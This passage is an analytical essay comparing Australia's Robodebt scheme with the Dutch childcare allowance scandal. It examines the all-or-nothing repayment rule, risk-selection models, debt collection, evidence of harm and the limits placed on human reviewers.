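### How €115.44 cost a year's allowance

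The benefits office made an exception to the all-or-nothing rule for "rounding differences" between the cost of the care and the payments parents could prove, but did not define how large these could be.

In April 2019, the Council of State decided a case in which childcare for 2013 had cost €11,891 and the parent could prove payments of €11,775.56. The gap was €115.44, or just under 1 percent. The parent had paid every month after receiving an invoice. The office still set the allowance for the whole year at zero, and the court rejected that decision.

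A proportional correction would have been easy to calculate. Suppose the state covered 80 percent of this parent's costs. The allowance would be €9,512.80 on the full cost and €9,420.45 on the proven cost. The parent would lose €92.35 under a proportional correction and €9,512.80 under the all-or-nothing rule, about 103 times as much.

That ratio does not depend on the 80 percent. If C is the total cost and P the proven part, the all-or-nothing rule cost the parent C/(C − P) times as much as a proportional correction would have. The rule was therefore most disproportionate for parents who had come closest to complying. A parent who could prove half the costs lost twice as much, and one who could prove 99 percent lost a hundred times as much.

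The real parent would have owed some money under either method, because the advances for 2013 exceeded the total cost of the care. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent also lost the allowance on €11,775.56 of payments that they could prove.

Other cases show how unpredictable the exception for small differences was. The 2016 and 2018 figures below come from *Omzien in verwondering*, the interim report of the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, a government-appointed committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner.

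| Council of State ruling | Cost of care in the year | Not proved | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | €9,589.20 | €296.20 | 3.1% | No allowance |
| January 2018 | €17,061.86 | €190.21 | 1.1% | Not accepted as a rounding difference |
| April 2019 | €11,891.00 | €115.44 | 1.0% | Too small to justify zero |

Parents could lose the allowance over a price discrepancy as well as unpaid bills. The Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen quotes guidance for staff who handled objections from parents in the Eindhoven case. Under this guidance, if the contract gave an hourly price of €6.50 and the invoice listed €5.90, the care had not taken place under the contract and the parent had no right to an allowance, even though the lower price would have saved the state money. A parent who had paid from January to September but not from October to December lost the right to an allowance for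 all twelve months. A proportional correction would have left that parent with about three quarters of it.

When the office set an allowance at zero, it reclaimed about €5,400 on average, and it did this to some 2,800 people a year. These cases made up only 1 percent of childcare reclaims, so an auditor looking at system-wide averages could easily have missed them. Among parents who were studying or in a programme to return to work, the share was 7 percent.

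### Why the poorest parents owed the most

The state pays a larger share of the costs for families with low incomes, so they have more to lose when the allowance falls to zero. At today's rates, a family with the lowest income and childcare costs of €10,000 receives up to €9,600. A family with a high income receives about €3,300 for the same care. If both fail to prove €100 of their costs, the poorer family has to repay almost three times as much. A proportional correction would take €96 from the poorer family and €33 from the richer one.

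The difference is even larger relative to what the parents had to pay themselves. If the poorer family pays none of its €400 contribution, it loses €9,600, which is 24 times the unpaid amount. If the richer family pays none of its contribution of about €6,700, it loses only about half the unpaid amount.

Neither family still has the money, since the allowance went to the childminder or the childcare centre. The Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen also found that 8 percent of families with childcare allowance received all four Dutch allowances. These families had the lowest incomes and often the highest advances. The office could deduct a childcare debt from their other allowances.

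### The benefits office's defence

A paper by Zijlstra, which the House of Representatives of the States General published with its report, quotes the benefits office's explanation of its position to the Council of State in the case decided in June 2016. Besides holding that the law left no choice, the office objected to letting parents keep the allowance if they could prove, say, 95 percent of their costs, because it considered any such percentage arbitrary and expected parents to adjust their behaviour to it. In the litigation that ended the rule in 2019, it argued that partial awards would weaken the incentive to report costs correctly from the start.

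The office was right that a 95 percent threshold is arbitrary, since a parent who could prove 94.9 percent would lose everything while one who could prove 95 percent would lose nothing. A proportional correction avoids this problem because it has no threshold. The office's own rule had one, somewhere just below 100 percent, and parents could not know where it was.

The argument about incentives is stronger. If parents who overstate their childcare costs only have to repay the excess when they are caught, they lose nothing by doing so and sometimes keep the extra money. A simple calculation shows how large a fine would have to be to prevent this.

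Let g be the extra allowance a parent gets by overstating costs, and q the probability that the office detects this. A parent who is caught repays g and pays a fine F, while one who isn't caught keeps g, so the expected gain is (1 − q)g − qF. Overstating costs has no expected gain when F is at least (1 − q)g/q. If g is €500 and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the fine has to be at least €4,500.

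This is not far below the average of €5,400 that parents had to repay when the office set their allowance at zero. A defender of the rule could therefore argue that, with few checks, deterrence required a loss of roughly that size.

But the size of the penalty did not depend on the size of the gain. With the same 10 percent chance of detection, the €92.35 at stake in the €115.44 case would call for a fine of about €830. Under the rule, the office took €9,420 on top of the €92.35, more than eleven times that fine. A penalty that large would only be necessary if the office checked fewer than one claim in a hundred. Parents who could not prove one payment also had nothing more to lose by leaving their other bills unpaid, because they had already lost the year's allowance.

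### Why deterrence does not justify penalising honest mistakes

The calculation assumes that a parent weighs a gain against a risk. A fine cannot deter someone from losing a receipt, because they did not choose to lose it. Suppose that out of 1,000 parents, 20 deliberately overstate their costs and 200 make an honest mistake. If the office checks one parent in ten and charges a €4,500 fine for any incorrect papers it finds, it can expect to collect €9,000 from two cheats and €90,000 from twenty honest parents. These numbers are invented, but honest parents will pay most of the fines wherever honest mistakes are much more common than fraud.

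Penalising honest parents also weakens the deterrent. Let e be the probability that an honest parent who is checked is fined. An honest parent then expects to lose qeF, and the fine needed to deter cheating rises to (1 − q)g/(q(1 − e)). If half of the honest parents who are checked are fined, the necessary fine doubles from €4,500 to €9,000. If nearly all of them are fined, no realistic fine is high enough, because honest parents are almost as likely as cheats to be fined when checked.

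In the Eindhoven case, the authorities had found no evidence of fraud at the agency, but officials left only 10 of its clients' 292 claims for 2013 unchanged. Because almost every claim failed the check, the results did not separate fraud from ordinary paperwork problems.

Many of the faults were outside the parents' control, which weakens a better argument for strictness, that it makes people keep proper records. It may make them keep receipts, but the agency usually drew up the contract and the annual statement. Better records would not have helped the parent in the €115.44 case, who also had €1,556 of unpaid bills for 2014 because the benefits office had stopped her advances during the year. The Council of State held that she could not be blamed for this.

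Dutch law already had separate fines for giving false information, including higher ones for intent or gross negligence. The office could have reclaimed the unproved part from everyone and fined those who had cheated. The all-or-nothing rule let it impose a much larger loss without having to establish whether a parent had been dishonest.

The office could also have checked more claims. If the chance of detection rises from 10 to 50 percent, the fine needed to deter a €500 gain falls from €4,500 to €500, and at 90 percent it is only €56. Software can make such checks cheap when reliable payment records exist. By 2016 these records were improving, because childminding agencies had to receive parents' payments and pass them on to the childminders. The office told the court this was one reason disputes about partial payment were becoming rarer. It was also a reason the office no longer needed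 such a severe rule.

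## Selecting people, demanding proof and collecting the money

Both agencies had to choose whose payments to examine before they could calculate a debt. DHS compared people's tax records with what they had reported to Centrelink. The Dutch benefits office used a computer model to select individual applications, and it also treated all clients of childcare agencies it distrusted as suspects.

### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

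Under Australia's older system, compliance officers who could not clear up a mismatch with the recipient asked the employer for pay details. According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), DHS under Robodebt instead treated the tax figure as its main evidence of income, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

DHS also looked much further back, starting with the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13. The government later added five more. A mismatch does not always mean an overpayment, but the planners seem to have assumed that the hundreds of thousands of mismatches in each old year meant a large stock of unpaid debts. Staff had already investigated the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year, and the Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money. Robodebt therefore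 mostly targeted people whom DHS had earlier had less reason to suspect.

DHS needed old data to go back that far. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the Royal Commission concluded that DHS had kept matched tax data it should have destroyed under its own 2004 protocol. Voluntary privacy guidelines also called for a decision on each match within 90 days. The Royal Commission saw a "serious question" over whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the information. An auditor who compared the age of the data with the protocol would have found a problem with the earliest reviews, even without understanding averaging.

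The last trial group for the online system had about 1,000 people. In September 2016 DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, although it knew the system still had faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared. It could also count the same wages twice if the employer's name differed between the two sets of records, which made an honest report look false. DHS had planned to test the screens with users in 2017, after the launch.

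DHS meant to offer some vulnerable people a review with help from staff, and relied on indicators in their files to identify them. Officials decided that the indicators for released prisoners and for people with major caring responsibilities were irrelevant to these reviews, so those groups did not get the offer. For at least part of the scheme, neither did people whose indicator had lapsed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that indicators never expire automatically, and that the technical specification of any compliance program include how it will exclude the people it is not meant to cover.

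### The Dutch risk model and nationality

Until 2011 the Dutch benefits office had such poor computer systems that it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. After the Bulgarian fraud of 2013, the government wanted more checks before payment, and a newer system made this possible on a larger scale.

A risk-classification model selected applications for staff to check by hand, and staff could ask for more documents. According to the 2020 committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, the model was self-learning, meaning it derived its patterns from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators. The model determined who had to undergo a check that an honest parent could easily fail under the all-or-nothing rule, but it did not itself set anyone's allowance at zero.

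One of the indicators was Dutch citizenship, which the office determined from applicants' nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality had made the process improper and discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018. To learn how much it changed the selection, an investigator would have to compare the same applications' scores with and without the indicator.

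A self-learning model can also make an existing bias worse. Suppose 10 percent of parents in each of two groups of 1,000 make paperwork errors, and the office checks 100 parents in one group and 300 in the other. It finds 10 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. If the office then trains the model on all 2,000 applications and counts the unchecked ones as correct, the second group appears to make three times as many errors, and the model will select even more of its members for checks. The office can avoid this problem by training the model only on applications that staff have checked, as long as they check both groups equally strictly. An auditor therefore needs to know where the training examples came from as well as which indicators the model uses.

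The model also depends on how officials label the applications it learns from. If they mark applications as incorrect because of missing signatures, the model will learn to find people who have trouble with paperwork, who may have little in common with fraudsters.

The office also had a financial reason to find errors. Under a 2013 business case, it received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn this back every year by awarding fewer incorrect allowances. Its directors ran the office on that basis until 2019. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance at the time, testified that he knew of the business case but not that the office would carry it out in this way. Australia's DHS had a similar incentive because it measured the online programme's success by how much money it saved.

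### Stopping payments to whole groups

The tax authority had a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), for finding agencies that made fraud possible. The Eindhoven case became known as CAF 11.

In such cases the team investigated an agency and passed its suspicions to the benefits office, which could then stop the allowances of all the agency's clients. It sometimes did so mid-year and without warning, before anyone had looked at any parent's circumstances. It then asked the parents for documents and checked them unusually strictly. In CAF 11 the office pursued the parents even after the authorities had consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutors and found no evidence of fraud. The Council of State later condemned how the office had stopped their payments.

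A similar project by the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment in late 2013 was meant to drive bad childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the allowances of parents whose records contained errors, so that the agencies would lose their income. The proposal described these parents as "committing fraud" and stated that most agencies had inaccuracies in their contracts or timesheets. A large share of parents who used a childminder could therefore have come under suspicion because of errors in documents that their agency had drawn up.

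Senior tax officials knew that group stops would affect innocent people. In 2015 they listed the "80% wrong/20% correct" approach as a dilemma to raise with politicians. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the 2020 committee could not find out what had happened to it. The committee also found no figures behind the 80 percent, which was only an assumption.

Even if the assumption had been right, applying it to the 317 parents in CAF 11 would have stopped the allowances of about 63 people who had done nothing wrong. The office's own results could not confirm the assumption either, because its checks in CAF 11 were so strict that almost any group of parents would have appeared to prove it.

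Peter Veld, who headed the tax authority when the team began, testified that he had accepted the approach on condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected. The committee found that getting a correction was almost impossible in practice, partly because the office did not explain its decisions clearly and took far too long to handle objections. Stopping a whole group's payments also harms parents immediately, because they still have to pay for childcare while they wait for an answer. The office could have kept paying while it checked the files and recovered any excess later, as it did with ordinary advances.

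### What the Australian letters asked for

In its first letter, DHS listed an employer, an amount of income and the period in which the recipient had supposedly earned it, and told the recipient to confirm or correct these details online. The wording, which included "You need to tell us", suggested a legal duty to reply, but DHS had not issued the letter as a formal notice under the law that allows it to demand information.

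DHS deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. Its staff had used "behavioural insights" to design the process and wanted to force people to respond online, because the savings depended on keeping them away from employees. Compliance officers also had instructions to send callers back to the website.

People then had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. When the scheme started, DHS's website advised people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Some recipients did not want to approach a former boss because they had parted on bad terms or were embarrassed to reveal they had been on benefits.

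Answering honestly could also produce a false debt. Many people recognised the figure as their income for the year and confirmed it. DHS did not warn them that it would average the amount, often over months when they had not worked. The café worker in the earlier example, who had earned A$26,000, could have confirmed that figure and so accepted a debt of A$5,850.

Joel Townsend of Monash University's law clinics told the lawyers' magazine LSJ that the system "effectively shifted the onus" of proof from Centrelink to recipients. DHS's usual defence was that it used averaging only as a last resort, after giving people a chance to supply better information. It is reasonable to ask people about their own earnings, which they may know best. But DHS could compel companies to hand over old payroll records, and its compliance officers had routinely done so before Robodebt. Under Robodebt, DHS left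 this work to recipients, who could not compel a former employer to hand over anything.

### How silence became evidence of debt

If nobody answered, the system averaged the tax figure and raised a debt. DHS had good reason to expect that many people would not answer. In its 2015 test on 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond, according to the Attorney-General's Department, far more than the budget proposal had assumed. DHS wrote to former recipients at the postal address or online account it had on record, and many had moved or no longer checked the account.

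By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. They included people who had confirmed their annual income and people who had never replied. DHS later required a manual step before averaging, but from 2017–18 to 2019–20 it still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations.

A failure to reply is evidence of debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't. Let p be the share of recipients with a mismatch who owe money, a the share of these debtors who don't reply, and b the share of non-debtors with a mismatch who don't reply. The share of non-repliers who owe money is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b).

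If p is 30 percent and 60 percent of both groups stay silent, 30 percent of the silent people are debtors, so the agency has learned nothing from their silence. People who know they were overpaid may well be more likely to ignore a letter. But even if 80 percent of debtors and 50 percent of non-debtors stay silent, only 41 percent of the silent people owe anything. These numbers are invented, and the true share of debtors may have been higher, but the agency cannot tell from silence how much a person owes, whatever the share.

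DHS had evidence that its debt estimates were poor. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. O'Brien and Chen (2024) add in *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* that most of the errors made the debt too large. The 95 percent includes differences of any size, so some of these debts may have been only slightly wrong. Even so, DHS could not reasonably assume that it would bill people accurately when they did not answer its letters.

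DHS nevertheless added the 10 percent penalty. By law, it could charge this on the part of a debt that arose because the person had refused or failed to provide information without a reasonable excuse. Parliament of Australia's *Debt recovery*, a chapter from a 2017 Senate committee inquiry, notes that until July 2016 the department's letters did not tell people they could ask for a waiver on that ground. The online system then applied the penalty automatically, even to people DHS had never reached, so their silence was treated as both proof of a debt and misconduct. After the Commonwealth Ombudsman raised the problem, DHS stopped automatically charging the penalty to people who had not been in contact.

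### What Dutch parents had to prove

Dutch parents usually knew that the benefits office wanted something from them, but could find its demands impossible to meet. They had to show that they had a valid contract, had used the hours of care they claimed and had paid for them. Because the office did many of its early checks years after paying the benefit, parents might have to find old bank statements and timesheets, much as Australians had to find old payslips.

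The team's weekly reports show that officials in the CAF cases began by assuming that parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith or to have their applications in order. Officials then looked for faults, and a parent could have to repay several years of allowance because of one missing piece of evidence.

The National Ombudsman pointed out that the office had a legal duty to give parents a second chance to supply missing documents. Until 2020 it did this only in CAF cases, fraud investigations and other intensive checks. A second request takes little work, and it would have let parents quickly fix faults such as a missing signature.

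Both agencies made recipients bear the whole risk of incomplete records. DHS substituted an estimate when an Australian did not produce payslips, while the Dutch benefits office set the allowance to zero when a parent did not produce a document, even if it had good evidence of everything else. A designer can test for either fault by entering a case with one document missing and checking whether the result changes by roughly the amount that the document would have proved.

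### Debt collectors, deductions and tax refunds in Australia

How DHS collected debts depended on whether the person was still on benefits. About 40 percent of the people with debts from the online system were, and DHS could deduct money from their payments without first going to court, as a private creditor would have to. The Launceston Community Legal Centre told the Senate committee that the standard deduction was 15 percent of the benefit, though people could negotiate a lower rate. By contrast, the state of Victoria does not allow creditors to take Commonwealth benefits to satisfy a court judgment, on the view that people need the whole payment to live on.

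DHS asked former recipients to agree to a payment plan and sent their debts to private collectors if they did not engage. It first told the Senate committee that it referred about 10 percent of its debts to collectors, and later said 20 percent. For debts from the online system, the figure was 42 percent, or 56,504 debts between July 2016 and February 2017. DHS had sent the letters for 6,600 of these to wrong addresses or online accounts, so about 5,000 people first learned of their supposed debt from a collector. In February 2017, DHS recalled all the online system debts it had referred.

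The collectors earned a commission on what they recovered. Between 2015 and 2021 the government paid three firms A$11,609,795 in connection with the scheme, according to O'Brien and Chen. The Royal Commission saw a conflict between the commission and the firms' duty to treat people well. DHS could give no policy reason for paying commission except that it was "long-standing practice". The tax office, by contrast, told the Senate committee that it paid its collectors a flat fee for each case.

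Senators heard that collectors called people repeatedly and threatened to seize their assets or take money from their wages, which private firms had no power to do. DHS shared the responsibility, because it managed the collectors' work closely and required them to warn people about the severe measures the government could take. Collectors were also supposed to have a reasonable basis for believing that a debt existed, but they could hardly have had one when DHS's notices did not explain how it had calculated the amount. Collectors had to return disputed debts to DHS, but many people did not know this.

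DHS could also take a person's tax refund. A 2016 law removed a six-year limit on recovering social security debts and allowed the government to stop some debtors from leaving the country. Michael Keenan, the human services minister, approved these travel bans for Robodebt debts in June 2018, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure." The Royal Commission later recommended restoring the six-year limit so that people on benefits would have the same protection as other debtors.

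Collection can cause hardship even if the debt is correct. The charity UnitingCare Queensland told the Senate committee about a 68-year-old pensioner who did owe A$11,000 from her time as a nurse. She had no savings and was having suicidal thoughts when she came for help. Centrelink refused to waive the debt, and the most she could afford was A$15 a fortnight. At that rate she would finish paying at 96. Every three months her payment plan lapsed automatically, she received another bill for the full amount, and her counsellor had to get the plan reinstated. She needed an official who could reduce or cancel the debt, or at least software that did not keep cancelling her payment plan.

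### The Dutch label of "malice or gross negligence"

Dutch parents who could not repay at once could ask the tax authority for a personal repayment plan. The authority refused if it thought the debt was probably due to malice or gross negligence ("opzet/grove schuld"). This label greatly affected how much a parent had to pay.

| | Personal plan | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | What the parent could afford | One twenty-fourth of the debt |
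| After two years | No further instalments, even if some debt remained | The parent had to have repaid everything |
| Recovery after that | Deductions from allowances and income tax refunds for three more years | Generally no time limit |

A labelled parent who owed €5,400, the average debt after a zero award, had to pay €225 a month. Under a personal plan, a parent who could afford only €50 a month would have paid €1,200 over two years and then faced only deductions for three years. A labelled parent who fell behind could lose a car or a home. The label could also disqualify people from debt counselling, and other organisations treated labelled people as fraudsters.

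Officials told the state secretary in late 2019 that the authority had refused about two-thirds of requests for personal plans on the grounds that the parent had acted with malice or gross negligence. In many cases no second assessor had looked at the decision. A common reason was that the parent had reported late that childcare had stopped, an easy mistake for a busy family to make.

Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a random sample and concluded that, by the standards of 2020, the label was unjustified in 94 percent of cases. An accusation of bad faith needs evidence, and in these cases the authority had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded its reason, or had not told the parent the reason. The figure therefore does not show how many of these people were innocent.

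The size of a parent's debt seems to have influenced how the authority judged the parent's character. The authority used a financial threshold when it applied the label, so parents with childcare debts received it more often than people with other benefit debts, which were usually smaller. In a February 2016 memo, officials proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The 2020 committee could not establish whether anyone had carried out the proposal.

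Such a threshold made the all-or-nothing rule even harsher, because officials could treat the large debt the rule had created as a sign of serious wrongdoing. Parents with low incomes had the most to repay, so they were most at risk of being judged this way, and they also most needed an affordable repayment plan. The 2019 memos confirmed that the label had often affected people with the largest debts and the lowest incomes.

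Officials applied the label by hand, and the 2016 proposal would have replaced their judgment with a single number. A safer procedure would have started from the parent's finances and required a second official to approve any finding of bad faith, with the evidence written down.

### What personal testimony shows about harm

Testimony is strongest on financial harm, because people who borrowed to pay a false debt would not otherwise have needed the loan. Australians took out loans, ran up credit card bills and emptied their retirement savings to repay Robodebt demands, as Information Age reported from the Royal Commission's findings. One mother told the inquiry that she could not afford her daughter's medical expenses, according to RNZ (2023). A man with an anxiety disorder described an A$11,000 debt notice as "the biggest trigger you can give to somebody".

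Such accounts show how the schemes harmed people, but not how often. People who suffered badly are more likely to give evidence to an inquiry than people who paid a small amount and forgot about it, while some of those who suffered most may be unable to speak. The Royal Commission likewise did not assume that the experience of the DHS employees who testified was universal. One former worker reported hearing several suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

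The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide. One was Rhys Cauzzo, who died in January 2017. The New Daily (2023) reports that a collection company had begun pursuing him about ten weeks earlier over a debt of about A$17,000, and had sent him six letters, called him 13 times and texted him. The government later reduced the debt to zero. DHS had known since September 2015 that he suffered from anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but had not put a vulnerability indicator on his file.

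The records show what officials knew, what the collector did and when. They support the family's view that the debt contributed to his death, and they show that DHS failed, whatever else was happening in his life. No single case can show what would have happened without the debt. The Royal Commission went beyond individual cases and said it was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind".

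### What official counts and comparisons show

Official counts show how many people a scheme affected better than they show how it harmed them. According to the Royal Commission, the Australian government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each. These figures measure the money wrongly taken, but not evictions, missed meals or illness. Services Australia had no figure for suicides, and the Royal Commission accepted that a reliable one would be hard to collect.

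Even a full count of deaths would not show how many the scheme caused. Among several hundred thousand people, some would die by suicide in any year, and people on benefits are more likely than others to be ill or in financial trouble already. Researchers would have to compare people who received a letter with similar people who did not. DHS sent its letters in weekly batches, which may have made this comparison possible. Researchers could compare rates of hospital admission or death between people DHS had already written to and people still waiting for a letter, provided that DHS had not contacted the riskiest cases first.

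Dutch researchers have made a comparison of this kind for children taken into care. According to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, the authorities placed more than 1,100 children of recognised victims outside their homes between 2015 and 2020. The number caused public outrage, but it does not show that the scandal led to the placements. Families with low incomes, debts or a single parent are more likely to come into contact with child protection, and they were also more likely to be victims of the scandal.

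In 2022 Statistics Netherlands therefore compared victims with similar families not known to be victims. It found no sign that being a victim had made child protection measures more likely. This is the best available evidence, and it counts against the claim that the scandal caused most of the placements.

It does not rule out that the scandal led to some of them. A comparison of averages can miss a serious effect that is limited to a few families. The result also depends on who counts as a victim. Suppose being harmed raised the risk by two percentage points, but only half of the recognised parents in a study had been harmed. The study would find an increase of only one point, which is harder to distinguish from chance. Unrecognised victims in the comparison group would reduce the difference further. Matching can only account for what the records contain, so it may miss differences in health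 or family support.

The study's result also concerns only one kind of harm. A family can lose its savings and car and sleep badly for years without ever coming to the attention of child protection. No statistical comparison is needed to show what caused the debts, since the benefits office created them and its rules determined how parents had to repay them.

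## Deciding what human reviewers can change

People worked on these cases throughout both schemes. Australian staff answered calls and keyed in payslips, and Dutch staff read whole files and wrote the decisions. But to correct a wrong debt, a person needs enough information to notice the mistake, the power to change the result, and time to look, and each agency withheld at least one of these from its staff.

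### What compliance officers did before Robodebt

Under the older Australian system, a mismatch between tax and benefit records started an investigation. A compliance officer searched the person's file for an explanation, then contacted the person to ask for one. If that failed, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records, and only then decided whether there was a debt. According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, officers averaged income in limited circumstances, often because the recipient agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

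An officer would have cleared up the case of the café worker in the earlier example by asking when the job ended.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes this as labour-intensive work by experienced staff, which apparently led to few overestimates and few complaints. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, because most people cannot check how an agency calculated their debt. Income apportionment lasted for about three decades although the law did not authorise it.

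Better evidence that the officers' checks mattered comes from a comparison in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the report of Australia's acting Ombudsman. About one in five of the officers' investigations appear to have ended without a debt, compared with only 6 percent of cases when DHS staff tested averaging on records from 2010–11. The two groups of cases differed, but DHS had picked the most suspicious files for its officers, so if anything their cases should have included fewer people who owed nothing.

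### How DHS took the officers out

In early 2014 a team in the DHS compliance branch was looking for ways to work faster. One of its directors, Jason Ryman, asked colleagues "why do we need to seek additional verification" before using data from a trusted source. Tax records could be trusted for a year's income, but officers had been using those checks to find out what people earned each fortnight.

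The team's first design, from March 2014, was milder than the later system in that DHS would give people a telephone number to call when it sent them the tax data. DHS had dropped the number by the time the online system started in 2016. Under both designs, DHS would apply the data if people did nothing.

A DHS lawyer, John Barnett, raised concerns about accuracy in July 2014. His division suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Another official, Tenille Collins, later told the Royal Commission that the consensus in talks with the lawyers was to leave inaccurate debts to internal reviews and appeals. Under that approach, a person would examine a debt only if the recipient objected after DHS had demanded the money.

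DHS did plan to have officers handle the riskiest cases through the old process and to put the rest through the new one. In November 2014 a manager, Jan Bailey, wrote that DHS had found mismatches for 260,000 people in 2013–14 but had the staff to review only about 30,000. Dividing the cases this way made sense as a way to recover the most money per hour of work, but it meant that the people least likely to owe anything would get the least careful examination.

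From July 2015, before the software was ready, officers worked through 100,000 mismatches by hand in what Services Australia lists as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". They followed the rules that DHS was planning to automate. Recipients who replied spoke to an officer who, as Glenn put it, was "capable of listening to explanations, making judgements" and guiding them through the process. If a recipient did not reply, the officer used the tax figure to raise a debt, as the software would later do, so these cases received no useful human review even though officers handled them entirely by hand.

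Glenn thought the planners had underestimated how much the conversations contributed to this stage. DHS planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17 through the new online system, almost forty times as many as in a normal year under the old process.

The remaining officers had little power to correct the results. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes a long-serving Centrelink worker who complained in January 2017 that officers "are not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence the person or employer had already provided. This is one worker's account, but it fits DHS's instruction to disregard people's own fortnightly reports unless someone had verified them. The system also had a high threshold for passing complicated cases to a human reviewer, though DHS later changed that threshold.

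One of Glenn's case studies shows how much a proper reassessment could change a debt. A woman he calls Ms C confirmed her annual earnings online and received a debt of A$4,386.09. One of her former employers had closed and another had archived its records. She asked for a reassessment in November 2016, but a debt collector demanded the full sum in December. An officer then mistakenly marked her case as completed, which triggered a letter telling her she owed nothing. In January 2017 a manual reassessment reduced the debt to A$507.55. By then she had written to a minister that she had lost her job because of the stress.

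The Royal Commission called the automation "extremely rigid" (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The software could take only the actions its rules defined, and would keep taking them until someone changed the rules. The Commission also concluded that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did" (IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

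The evidence supports the view that more staff would have protected people like Ms C, whose debt fell by 88 percent once somebody reviewed it properly. It is less clear that more staff would have protected people who never replied, because in 2015 officers manually raised debts against such people using the same unreliable figures.

### What returned after 2017

DHS brought back some of the human work over the next two years. *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019) is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's review of the changes. If a person did not reply, DHS would raise a debt only if it both had confirmation that its letter had arrived and had an officer try to call at least twice. Officers could again use their legal powers to obtain pay records for people who could not get or afford them.

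| Step | Before 2015 | Online system in 2016 | By late 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting the person | Officer | Automatic letter without the compliance team's number | Letter with the number, then at least two calls if there was no reply |
| Getting pay records | Officer, from the employer if necessary | Recipient | Recipient, with an officer's help in difficult cases |
| Filling gaps in the records | Officer, averaging in limited circumstances | Software, by averaging | Still averaging, after the attempts at contact |

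Around the time of these changes, the share of debts to which DHS added its penalty fell from about 71 percent before February 2017 to about 37 percent afterwards. The share that it later reduced or cancelled also fell, from 16 percent before May 2017 to 8 percent in the following sixteen months. Manthorpe took the second fall as a sign that DHS was overstating debts less often.

But DHS generally reduced a debt only after the person came forward with better information. The share of debts reduced could therefore have fallen because the debts were more accurate or because fewer people challenged them. People with recent debts had also had less time to challenge them. Most importantly, the government later cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, including those from after the changes, so the 92 percent of debts that DHS had left alone were not necessarily correct.

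Few people asked for a review. DHS wrote to 114,653 people who had received a debt before late May 2017 about their right to one. Of these, 4,857 contacted the department and 707 (0.6 percent) asked for a review. Since about three-quarters of the early results used averaging, tens of thousands of those who did not ask probably had a debt that the government later cancelled. An agency that reviews debts only on request will miss most of its mistakes if so few people ask.

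Contact with an officer did not always help either. Manthorpe describes Mr A, who had a disability and had never worked. His carer explained this to a compliance officer and said that a relative at the same address had a job. The officer told Mr A to get documents from the relative's employer to prove that the income was not his. Under DHS's guidelines, the officer should have referred the case as a suspected anomaly, which would have stopped the letters.

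DHS also found a safer use for automation. In July 2018 it introduced a tool to predict which cases would end in no debt or in one too small to pursue. By December DHS had closed about 67,000 cases this way without contacting anyone. In a trial with 2,155 cases, the tool had identified 93 percent of those that ended without a debt. An agency can let software close cases with much less supervision than it needs for raising debts, because closing a case by mistake loses the government some money it might have recovered, while a person on a low income may have to pay a debt raised by mistake.

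Officers did not regain the power to reject an income average as insufficient evidence. They could still use the average to calculate a debt after two unanswered calls.

### Dutch staff who had the file but not the power

Dutch officials often had all the information they needed. An official handling an objection could work out from the contract, invoices and bank statements that a parent had paid 99 percent of the costs, but still had to apply the all-or-nothing rule.

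An official who wanted to award the proven part of a claim would have had to go against the office's legal specialists and, for years, the highest court. It therefore made little difference to the official whether the law actually forbade partial awards or was only thought to.

Until the Council of State changed its interpretation in October 2019, additional reviewers would not have changed the outcome, because each would have had to follow the same rule and set the benefit at zero. Afterwards, officials with the same kind of file could reduce a claim in proportion to what was missing.

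Dutch officials had considerable discretion to be strict. They decided which agencies to distrust, how closely to check parents, and whether a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence. They had no comparable freedom to reduce a parent's debt. The Dutch House of Representatives' 2020 committee did not investigate lower-ranking officials, so its report does not show how many of them disagreed with the rule or found ways around it.

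To find out whether reviewers can change decisions, an auditor can ask for recent cases in which a reviewer reduced a repayment claim, and check what the reviewer relied on. If there are no such cases, either the original decisions are all correct, which is unlikely, or the reviewers cannot change them. Asking only whether a person looks at each case is less useful, because much of the Dutch process would have passed that test.

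### Where discretion goes when front-line staff lose it

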